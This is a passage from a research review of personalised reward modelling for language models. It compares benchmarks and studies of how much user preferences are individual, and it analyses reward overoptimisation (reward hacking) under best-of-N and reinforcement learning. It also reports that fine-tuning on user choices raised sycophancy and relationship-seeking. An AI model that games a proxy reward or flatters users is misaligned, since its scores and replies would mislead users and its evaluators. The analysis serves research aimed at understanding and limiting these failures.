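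The paper also reports that the five ratings have little correlation with whether an answer was chosen, and presents this as evidence that personalisation is separate. However, this correlation pools answers to different questions, so score differences between questions can weaken it. Comparing the two answers within each pair avoids this problem and gives the figures of 70% and 73%.

The training data has a similar weakness. For each of 10,000 pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen answer with a persona in its prompt and the rejected answer without one. The described procedure does not match the two answers on length or detail. A reward model could learn to prefer answers that look personalised, whether or not they suit the person.

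Tao and colleagues added these pairs to 3,632 HelpSteer2 pairs with large differences in helpfulness. The table shows accuracy on the persona questions.

| Base model | Easy: HelpSteer2 only | Easy: with persona pairs | Hard: HelpSteer2 only | Hard: with persona pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.6% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% | 88.7% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 71.7% | 88.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |

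Accuracy rose by 17 to 52 points on easy pairs, which resemble the training pairs, and by 2 to 4 points on hard ones, where the raters agreed only moderately. This is what we'd expect if the models had mostly learned to recognise personalised-looking text. But the hard pairs are difficult for any model, and even with the persona in its prompt, GPT-4.1 gets only 69% of them right. In a better training set, the rejected answer would be one written for a different persona, so that it looked just as personalised but suited someone else.

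### Reward models in place of people

Real users supply few choices each, which makes personalisation hard to study at scale. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2024) therefore simulates users by combining reward models. Its dataset contains eight responses to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, all from chatbots that were strong at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The dataset relies on the chatbots' strength to hold quality constant, and nobody inspected the responses by hand.

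The score that simulated user u gives to a response is a weighted sum of the scores from ten open reward models:

R_u(x, y) = w_1 R_1(x, y) + w_2 R_2(x, y) + … + w_10 R_10(x, y)

The weights are random and add up to 1. The hypothesis is that reward models largely agree when one response is good and the other bad, because they learned from pairs like that, but differ when all the responses are good.

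The simulated users do differ in which responses they prefer. In populations of 1,000, a majority voted for the same response on only about half of the prompts. For comparison, Zollo and colleagues gave a single reward model descriptions of 500 different people, and a majority of the resulting votes went to the same response on close to 90% of prompts.

Whether these differences are a matter of taste is less clear. In the earlier notation for score gaps, reward model b has the gap S_b = Q + T_avg + B_b, where Q is general quality, T_avg is average taste and B_b is the model's own bias. Suppose that all ten models have the same scale and learned the same Q and T_avg. Since the weights add up to 1, the user's gap is

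Q + T_avg + w_1 B_1 + … + w_10 B_10

The simulated users then differ only in how they mix the ten biases. Some of these biases will reflect taste, because the reward models may have learned from groups of raters with different average tastes. The rest will be errors, such as giving too much weight to length or missing a false claim.

Reward model errors probably play a large part. In Frick and colleagues' tests, even Athene-RM-70B disagreed with voters on a third of pairs. When responses are close in quality, as they should be in these datasets, even a small error can change which one scores higher.

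Zollo and colleagues found that the simulated users disagreed more on prompts containing words like "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". Differences in taste would produce this pattern, but so could errors, since Padmakumar and colleagues found that a reward model was less accurate on open-ended prompts.

The only comparison with people uses OpinionQA, a set of survey questions on topics such as science and politics. Zollo and colleagues compared the spread of answers among their simulated users with that of the US public. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the similarity was 0.839, higher than for any language model in the original OpinionQA study. However, ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scores 0.79 to 0.83 for the demographic groups the paper lists, so a high score doesn't require a good model of people. The measure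 also compares whole populations, so it can't show that any simulated user chooses as some real person would.

Two experiments could help separate taste from error. One is to train the same reward model several times on the same data, as Wang and colleagues did with ten random orders of HH-RLHF. Because every copy learns from the same raters, disagreement between the copies shows how much variation comes from training alone. The other is to test whether a particular set of weights predicts any real people's later choices better than equal weights do.

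Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a test environment for personalisation methods, without claiming that they closely resemble people. A consistent hidden preference may be useful for testing those methods wherever it comes from. But we can't use the simulation to estimate how much real users differ, especially since a setting in the random draw of weights controls how varied the simulated users are.

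### Letting every response win once

Another design does not require responses of equal quality. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to a preference that the prompt conveys. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response is the best of the four.

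In one example, both responses define armed robbery. The terse, highly formal one is paired with a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, and the casual, wordy one with a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

Each response is the right choice for its own prompt and a wrong choice for the other three. For any two responses A and B, A should be preferred under A's prompt and B under B's. A reward model that ignores the difference between the prompts will favour the same response both times, so its accuracy will be 50% even if A is far better written than B. If it has to pick the best of all four, its accuracy will be 25%.

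RM-Mistral-7B scored almost exactly at chance, with 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on the best of four. The best reward model, an 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3, got 70.0% and 49.2%. Its lead over 50% must come from matching responses to prompts, because general differences in quality between the responses cancel out. Some of that matching may be superficial, since a language model wrote each prompt after reading the response that the prompt had to favour, and the two may share wording.

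Differences in quality can still lower a model's accuracy, because the model may keep picking the best-written response under the wrong prompt. Zhou and Li limit this by having language models rate the responses and requiring each set of four to average at least 7 out of 10. They also check that maths and code answers are correct.

However, RMGAP doesn't measure personal preference. Nearly everyone who needs a definition for a legal document would want the formal one, so once the prompt states that need, the formal definition is the better response by general standards. A general reward model could in principle get every pair right without knowing anything about the user.

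### What would show that quality is equal

The same design could work for personal preference if two users asked the same question and the right answer for each was the wrong answer for the other. Any model without information about the users would score exactly 50%, whatever the quality of the answers. Shen and colleagues came close to this design when they compared stories for a librarian with stories for an editor. *Personalized RewardBench* can't use this design with its current pairs because no two users share a question.

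This kind of swap stops quality from affecting the overall result, but it doesn't make the two answers equally good. Equal quality still matters to anyone who wants to treat a single choice as evidence of taste. Checking for it would require raters who know neither the user nor the user's criteria to compare the answers side by side, with ties allowed. If quality is equal, they should pick the chosen answer in about half of the pairs where they have a preference. With about 2,400 such pairs, the margin of error would be 2 percentage points.

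Several raters would have to judge each pair, because judgments could split 50–50 overall even if the chosen answer were much better in half the pairs and much worse in the other half. This check wouldn't separate general quality from shared taste, but a dataset meant to isolate personal preference has to balance both anyway.

Existing judges can miss what people's choices have in common, as the Llama judges did on PersonalRewardBench. Researchers should therefore also train a model on part of the dataset, without giving it user information, and test it on the rest.

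A last check is to give a personalised reward model the wrong user's criteria. Its accuracy should fall to or below that of a model given no information about the user. If it stays higher, the model is probably responding to signs of personalisation, such as extra detail, rather than to how well the response fits the criteria. Neither Tao and colleagues nor *Personalized RewardBench* reports this test, although both have the personas or criteria needed to run it.

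## How much of what people prefer is personal once general quality is accounted for?

In data from real users, very little of what models can predict is personal. A model trained on everyone's choices predicts a person's next choice about as well as one that also uses that person's past choices. Using past choices helps much more in experiments with simulated users, but their designers decided in advance how much the users would differ. Real people do have stable tastes of their own, but these seem weak compared with the preferences people share, and most datasets have too few choices per person to measure individual tastes well.

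### How much could information about the user help?

Suppose again that users split 60–40 between the long and short necklace answers. A pooled model does best by always predicting the long answer, which makes it right 60% of the time. A perfect personalised model is right 100% of the time if every user's choice is firm, but still only 60% if every user chooses at random with those odds. In general, if p_u is the chance that user u picks the long answer, information about the user can add at most

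average of max(p_u, 1 − p_u) − max(average p_u, 1 − average p_u)

to the accuracy. This is never negative. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same comparison to argue for reward models that adapt to the user.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "room for personalisation" as the gap between the accuracy of a non-personalised reward model and the consistency of users' own choices. This gap is only an upper limit on what personal information can add, because a better non-personalised model could also close part of it.

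### Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts

*LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, personalises an existing reward model without retraining it. It takes the model's embedding, or numerical summary, of each response and learns a few directions that all users share, then gives each user their own weight on each direction. A new user adds only these weights to learn, so a few of that user's choices might be enough. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a single direction for length can't represent both a user who likes long answers and one who dislikes them.

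*LoRe* reports better predictions than earlier methods for both familiar and new users, but Eldagla and colleagues found that an error in the released code had inflated the accuracy. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, so brackets and quotation marks identified the rejected response in every pair. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. *LoRe*'s developers told them that the bug had affected the published figures.

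Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, adds the split between shared weights w̄ and personal deviations δ_u, and allows negative weights. Training fits the directions, w̄, and every δ_u together, with separate penalties on large shared and personal terms. Setting every δ_u to zero after training shows how much the personal terms contributed to accuracy.

The test used Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by people in five countries. It covered 200 English-language users, with a median of 225 pairs each, and used embeddings from an 8B Skywork reward model. On held-out pairs, the original reward model was 64.0% accurate. Reward Basis Decomposition was 3.0 points more accurate, and *LoRe* was 3.2 points less accurate because it had memorised its training pairs.

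The whole gain came from the shared direction. Including the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The result did not change when the penalty on these terms was removed, or when the test was restricted to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

The personal terms didn't help with new users either. For 60 people outside the training data, the shared direction alone was 66.6% accurate. Fitting a personal term to five of a person's choices lowered this to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%.

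The shared direction reflects general quality but also something specific to the dataset's raters or the responses they saw. When Eldagla and colleagues split the Community Alignment users into two groups, the direction fitted to one group predicted the other group's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that group's own direction. But a direction fitted to PRISM, a different dataset, was only 59.8% accurate on Community Alignment, worse than the original reward model.

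### Would the method find personal preferences if they were there?

As a check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users with known and often opposite tastes, who all judged responses from the same pool. One shared direction predicted these users' choices with 52% accuracy, while each user's own direction reached 91%. Using another user's direction instead lowered accuracy by about 40 points for the simulated users but barely changed it on PRISM and Community Alignment.

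They then added an artificial preference to PRISM itself by changing the embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, even with about 15 pairs per user. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences in a dataset of this size.

However, the planted preference was very strong. At the weakest reported setting, it was half as large as the typical difference between the embeddings of two real responses. The result makes it unlikely that PRISM users fall into camps with strong opposite tastes of this kind, but it doesn't rule out weaker ones. Even with simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own direction rather than someone else's.

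### Bringing real users back

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice a chatbot trained on their own choices, which prediction accuracy doesn't measure. For the original PRISM study in late 2023, 1,500 participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts, rated responses from up to four chatbots at a time, and described what they wanted from an AI. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

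Participants talked to four models side by side in four conversations and rated them from 0 to 100. The personalised model started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training adjusted the whole model on PRISM choices and learned ten input vectors for each user. A pooled model was trained on the same choices with ordinary DPO and no user information. The other two were the original Llama model and a model with a description of the user in its prompt.

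| Model | Share of first choices after one response | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled fine-tuning produced three-quarters of the rating gain. Personalisation added another 1.5 points, a statistically significant but small difference. When participants' first choice was one of the two fine-tuned models, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time. After the full conversations, participants did not rank either of the two first significantly more often than the other.

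The pooled model may still have been somewhat personalised. People with different preferences ask about different things, so a model can learn from the prompt what a user is likely to want. The poor result for prompting is also weak evidence about current chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues used 8B and 70B Llama models with unoptimised prompts.

Much of what the models learned from fine-tuning was shared taste rather than obvious quality. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46.

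Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that were more specific, sycophantic or relationship-seeking, even after adjusting for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Specific answers are plausibly better for nearly everyone, unlike flattery. Kirk and colleagues warn that such traits may harm users over time, although their experiment measured only short-term reactions.

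### Simulated users miss individual preferences

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant from that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. Overall, the simulated users rated the four models much as the real participants did, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the two sets of model strengths.

They were much worse at predicting individuals. When GPT-4o read a participant's conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, its accuracy fell to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. For comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

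The order of presentation affected the simulated users far more than real ones. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first model shown as best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. When they judged the real conversations, they also ranked the personalised and pooled models in the opposite order from real users. We therefore can't use simulations of this kind to measure how much personalisation helps real people.

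### Stable tastes that barely improve predictions

People's tastes can differ consistently even if personalisation adds little. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each response, such as length, use of lists, refusal language and relevance to the prompt, and estimated how much each feature affected each person's ratings.

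Participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave to five of the twelve features, and they differed most on length. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses when the other features are equal.

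Participants' written feedback reflected the same taste. On average, a response one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.6 more rating points. The effect was weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. For someone who had done so in all their other conversations, it was an estimated 6.2 points lower, or roughly zero. But participants' stated priorities, such as how much they valued creativity relative to factual accuracy, didn't predict how much they rewarded length.

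Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helped predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. Their baseline was a pooled linear model with 65.8% accuracy.

| Change to the baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests and other feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's liking for particular chatbots | +0.13 |
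| Add the person's own weights on the features | −0.02 |
| Add the person's stated priorities | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Only the gain from feedback was clearly above zero, and that was before correcting for the twelve comparisons. The flexible model used decision trees, which can capture feature interactions that a linear model misses. Its gain was more than eight times the largest gain from personal information, so a personalised model that beats a weak pooled one may not have learned much about individuals.

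The personal weights failed partly because participants had a median of only six conversations each. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves, estimated the weights separately in each, and found an average correlation of 0.02 between them. Such a low correlation doesn't rule out real personal tastes, because simulated data with stable differences of the size they had estimated produced correlations of only 0.006 to 0.044.

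A rough calculation suggests that enough data to learn each person's exact weights on the five features would raise accuracy from about 67% to 69%. The twelve features, the chatbot's identity and the display position together explain about 26% of the variation in ratings of responses to the same prompt, and the exact weights would explain about another 7%. The calculation assumes that the features are independent and that ratings are normally distributed. Better estimates would be useful, but these tastes are far too small to produce the gap of more than 20 points in *Personalized RewardBench*, where a language model wrote the pairs from users' criteria.

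### Where personalisation helps more

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a larger effect in real people. Like Reward Basis Decomposition, its method represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base functions. It derives these functions from a table of past choices, with a row for each user and a column for each response pair, by finding a few patterns that explain most of the table. It then estimates a new user's weights from their choices between the pairs of responses whose outcomes are most uncertain. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

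Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could learn their preferences, then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. The personalised version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

That is a much bigger effect than in PRISM-X, but the comparison was only with default answers. If most volunteers wanted, say, more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, the same adjustment for everyone would also have won. The study had no control for this, whereas PRISM-X had the pooled model, which achieved most of the gain.

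Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind use almost the same formula, but train the whole reward model with information about who made each choice. Most of their experiments use simulated raters who either like or dislike each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs. After ten choices from a new rater, their model correctly predicted about 70% of the rater's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples, did no better than chance. Their model's advantage over a pooled model grew as the raters disagreed more.

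They also used existing reward models in place of raters, since these at least learned from real people's choices. Their method matched or beat a pooled model in most of these tests. But they kept only pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, so the results apply only to contested pairs.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutor that learns during a conversation. For each question, it shows a student two answers in different teaching styles, such as a proof and a worked example, and the student picks one. The system starts with what it learned from earlier students and then adapts to the current one. Compared with showing two random styles, it reduced how far the answers fell short of the student's favourite by 44–48%.

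A language model simulated the students. A system that learned only which styles are popular would also do better than random, so the 44–48% doesn't all reflect personal preference. Two of the researchers tried to predict the students' choices from their written profiles, and agreed on only 70% of comparisons. A description of someone's preferences often doesn't make clear which answer they would choose.

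### Gains depend on how much users disagree

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposing preferences | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators judging summaries | 49% | 81–87% |

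When users disagreed strongly, the difference between methods reached 36%. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers built in the disagreement. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, nearly all the methods performed alike. This fits the results from PRISM and Community Alignment, although personal taste probably matters less when five annotators judge summaries than when chatbot users ask their own questions.

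Personalisation can also help a few people a lot while barely changing the average. One of the simulated PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled reward model predicted this user's choices poorly, while a reward model trained only on that user's choices did well. A chatbot trained on pooled preferences could similarly fail a real user whose preferences are this unusual.

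Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at judging general quality. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately for each user. Fine-tuning on the two simulated datasets lowered its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench by up to 20%, a loss they call the "personalisation tax". Fine-tuning on TL;DR, where there was little personal preference to learn, left the scores about the same. A likely reason for the loss is that the new training data reflects the user's tastes but not a preference for safe and correct answers.

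### Why are the effects so small in real data?

The embeddings may have lost the relevant information. Training a reward model on pooled choices does little to preserve features that some people like and others dislike equally. In some support of this, Barreto and colleagues found that adapting the final layer of an ordinary reward model to each user worked no better than leaving it unchanged. But that test fitted a whole final layer to ten choices, while their own model had only 32 weights to fit, so overfitting could also explain the result.

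The planted preferences in Eldagla and colleagues' experiments can't rule out this problem, because the researchers defined those preferences using the embeddings themselves. But two other studies found small effects without relying on a general reward model's embeddings, which suggests the problem isn't the main cause. Chen and colleagues measured features directly from the text, and Kirk and colleagues retrained the language model itself.

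Personal terms may not have helped in PRISM because each person made too few choices. Six conversations are clearly too few to estimate twelve personal weights. This explanation fits Community Alignment less well, because personal terms didn't help there even for users with at least 250 pairs, though there were only 37 such users.

People's ratings are also unstable. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical items more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

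Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a participant rated the same prompt and response inconsistently. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a participant gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. These cases illustrate how ratings go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

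Such errors don't always cancel out when researchers pool the data. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the more consistent raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the pooled data can therefore learn some of this inconsistency as shared preference, making preferences look more widely shared than they are.

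Large differences in quality could also mask differences in taste. PRISM's responses came from 21 chatbots of varying ability, and the best and worst responses to a prompt typically differed by 52 rating points. When two responses are close enough for taste to matter, a 15-point fluctuation in ratings can easily reverse their order. But personalisation still added little in PRISM-X, where the four models were much closer in ability. The personalised model had learned from the original PRISM ratings, however, so it may have had few informative examples of each person's taste.

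Finally, personal preferences may be weak in short exchanges like these. PRISM's chatbots had instructions to keep responses under 50 words, which left little room for differences in detail, structure or teaching style. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for work might have much stronger preferences. To measure such preferences, researchers would need many choices from each person between responses of similar quality, and would have to repeat some pairs to check each person's consistency.

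## What happens when a model is optimised against the proxy?

Optimising a model against a general reward score usually improves its responses at first. If the optimisation continues, the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, because the reward model overrates a growing share of the top-scoring responses. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. More preference data and better reward models delay it, and several remedies reduce it, but they can't correct errors that all the available reward models share. Even a score with no errors would push a model toward the majority's taste.

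### Picking the highest score

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the best-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of about 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5.

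Its average quality is only 1.25, because quality supplies half of the variance in the score and therefore, on average, half of any high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality and error both average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

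Choosing the top-scoring response for a preference pair optimises against the proxy before any training begins. The top score is partly good luck and the lowest is partly bad luck, so the margin between them overstates the difference in quality. With 16 samples, the max–min rule gives an average reward margin of 5.0 but a quality gap of only 2.5. Training on these pairs with DPO then optimises against the proxy further.

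KL divergence measures how far selection moves the output from ordinary sampling. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share that a given response beats. Best-of-N makes that response N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

if no two responses have the same score. The table applies the formula and repeats the selection calculation for other values of N.

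| N | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 3.88 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Quality never falls in this example, so independent normal errors can't explain why max–min pairs got worse with more samples. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worst among the highest scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 is broken, with a quality of −2, but outscores every normal response. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is then broken 1.6% of the time, and its average quality is still 1.20. Average quality rises to 1.41 with 100 responses, but drops to −0.42 with 1,000, where the highest-scoring response is broken 63% of the time.

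### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect systematically. Human votes would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

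With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α reflects how useful the score is at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. This β is unrelated to the one in the DPO formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

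For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit on divergence, because each training step starts from the model that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

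Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but adding new data to make the set four times as large did. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

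Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score. A divergence limit that works for one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

Results for individual prompts are much less orderly than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top-scoring response out of 10 was "A sponge", which is correct. Its top response out of 100 was about a tornado, and out of 30,000 it was about a pothole. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, while the gold reward went from 0.48 to −0.34 to 0.55. Even the gold model therefore scored the pothole answer higher than the correct one.

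### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more preference data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026 version) provides one. In it, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the most KL divergence the developer allows.

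Their theory treats a prompt as a choice from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the smaller one applies:

1. The starting model chooses without knowing the gold rewards, so the reward of its choice varies around the average with standard deviation σ. The cheapest way to raise that average by Δ is to shift the whole distribution, which costs a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). A budget of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
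2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The most any method can do is find the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of m such rewards is at most σ√(2 log m).

The same upper limit applies to noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when M and K are large.

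The budget should therefore grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one gives the model more room to exploit errors without raising the limit. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so doubling the data justifies doubling the number of samples. If p is 0.01, a hundred times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 3,000) raises the limit by only 45%, from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. Nobody knows p in practice, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

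This theory explains why the gold reward stops rising but not why it then falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising harder against it never lowers the expected gold reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that extrapolate badly.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. They fitted a straight line in √log M to these peaks, ten at a time. Each line explained 97–99% of the variation (R²) with clean labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-N with an idealised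 form of reinforcement learning.

The data clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% for the smallest proxy. It hardly distinguishes √log M from log M, which explained 99.2% and 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit slightly better.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come partly from more varied prompts, not just more comparisons. The researchers also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer can't do without a similar measure.

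### The gold reward is not human satisfaction

In both sets of experiments, the gold reward comes from a general reward model. The curves show how well one reward model stands in for another, but they don't measure error in the gold model. As with model judges, the curves also miss any bias that both models share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture the mismatch between labels and what people want.

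There is some evidence that optimisation looks safer than it is when the results are judged by a reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) optimised models against small reward models, then judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases where further reinforcement learning made responses worse. Although PaLM 2 isn't a human judge either, its errors are less likely to match those of the reward models.

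### Accurate ranking doesn't guarantee better responses

A personalised reward model can also rank responses well but be a poor guide for writing them. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, using reward-guided decoding. At each step, this technique takes the language model's most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a reward to each one's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. It lets one language model serve many users without separate training for each.

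Each method was given two accuracies: how often the reward model alone ranked the user's preferred response first, and how often the combined decoding score did. On TLDR, a summarisation dataset whose users have one of two style preferences, the Kendall correlation between the two accuracies was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. At 0.08, only 54% of pairs of methods are in the same order on both measures. Only eight methods had both figures, so the true correlation could be quite different, but some gaps between the two accuracies were large. For example, MPU, a simple personalised method, was 77% accurate as a reward model and only 50–55% accurate in decoding.

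Personalisation helped on TLDR but not on PRISM. On TLDR, four personalised reward models beat the global one, which was 74% accurate. The best was PAL at 87%, followed by *LoRe* at 83%. On PRISM, the global reward model scored 77.9%, and the best personalised one scored 74.3%. Those figures use one test pair for each of 139 users, so their margin of error is about 7 points. On the full test set, the global model still leads by 64.5% to 62.7%. This fits the earlier evidence that personal terms add little on PRISM.

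Neither accuracy shows what a model will actually write, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. The chosen response is the researcher's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. A model can then write its own title, which they compare with the real one using ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. They also had each reward model judge whether the title it had guided was better than one written without guidance. These are the results with a 7B language model:

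| Method | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate, judged by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 | – |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Second global reward model | 84.7% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM (global, built for decoding) | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| *LoRe* (personalised) | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| User's past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The global reward model ranked titles 19 points more accurately than *LoRe*, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the researchers' real titles. The self-judged win rates are useless as evidence of quality. GenARM scored its own titles as better 99.8% of the time, although they matched the real titles slightly less well than unguided ones did.

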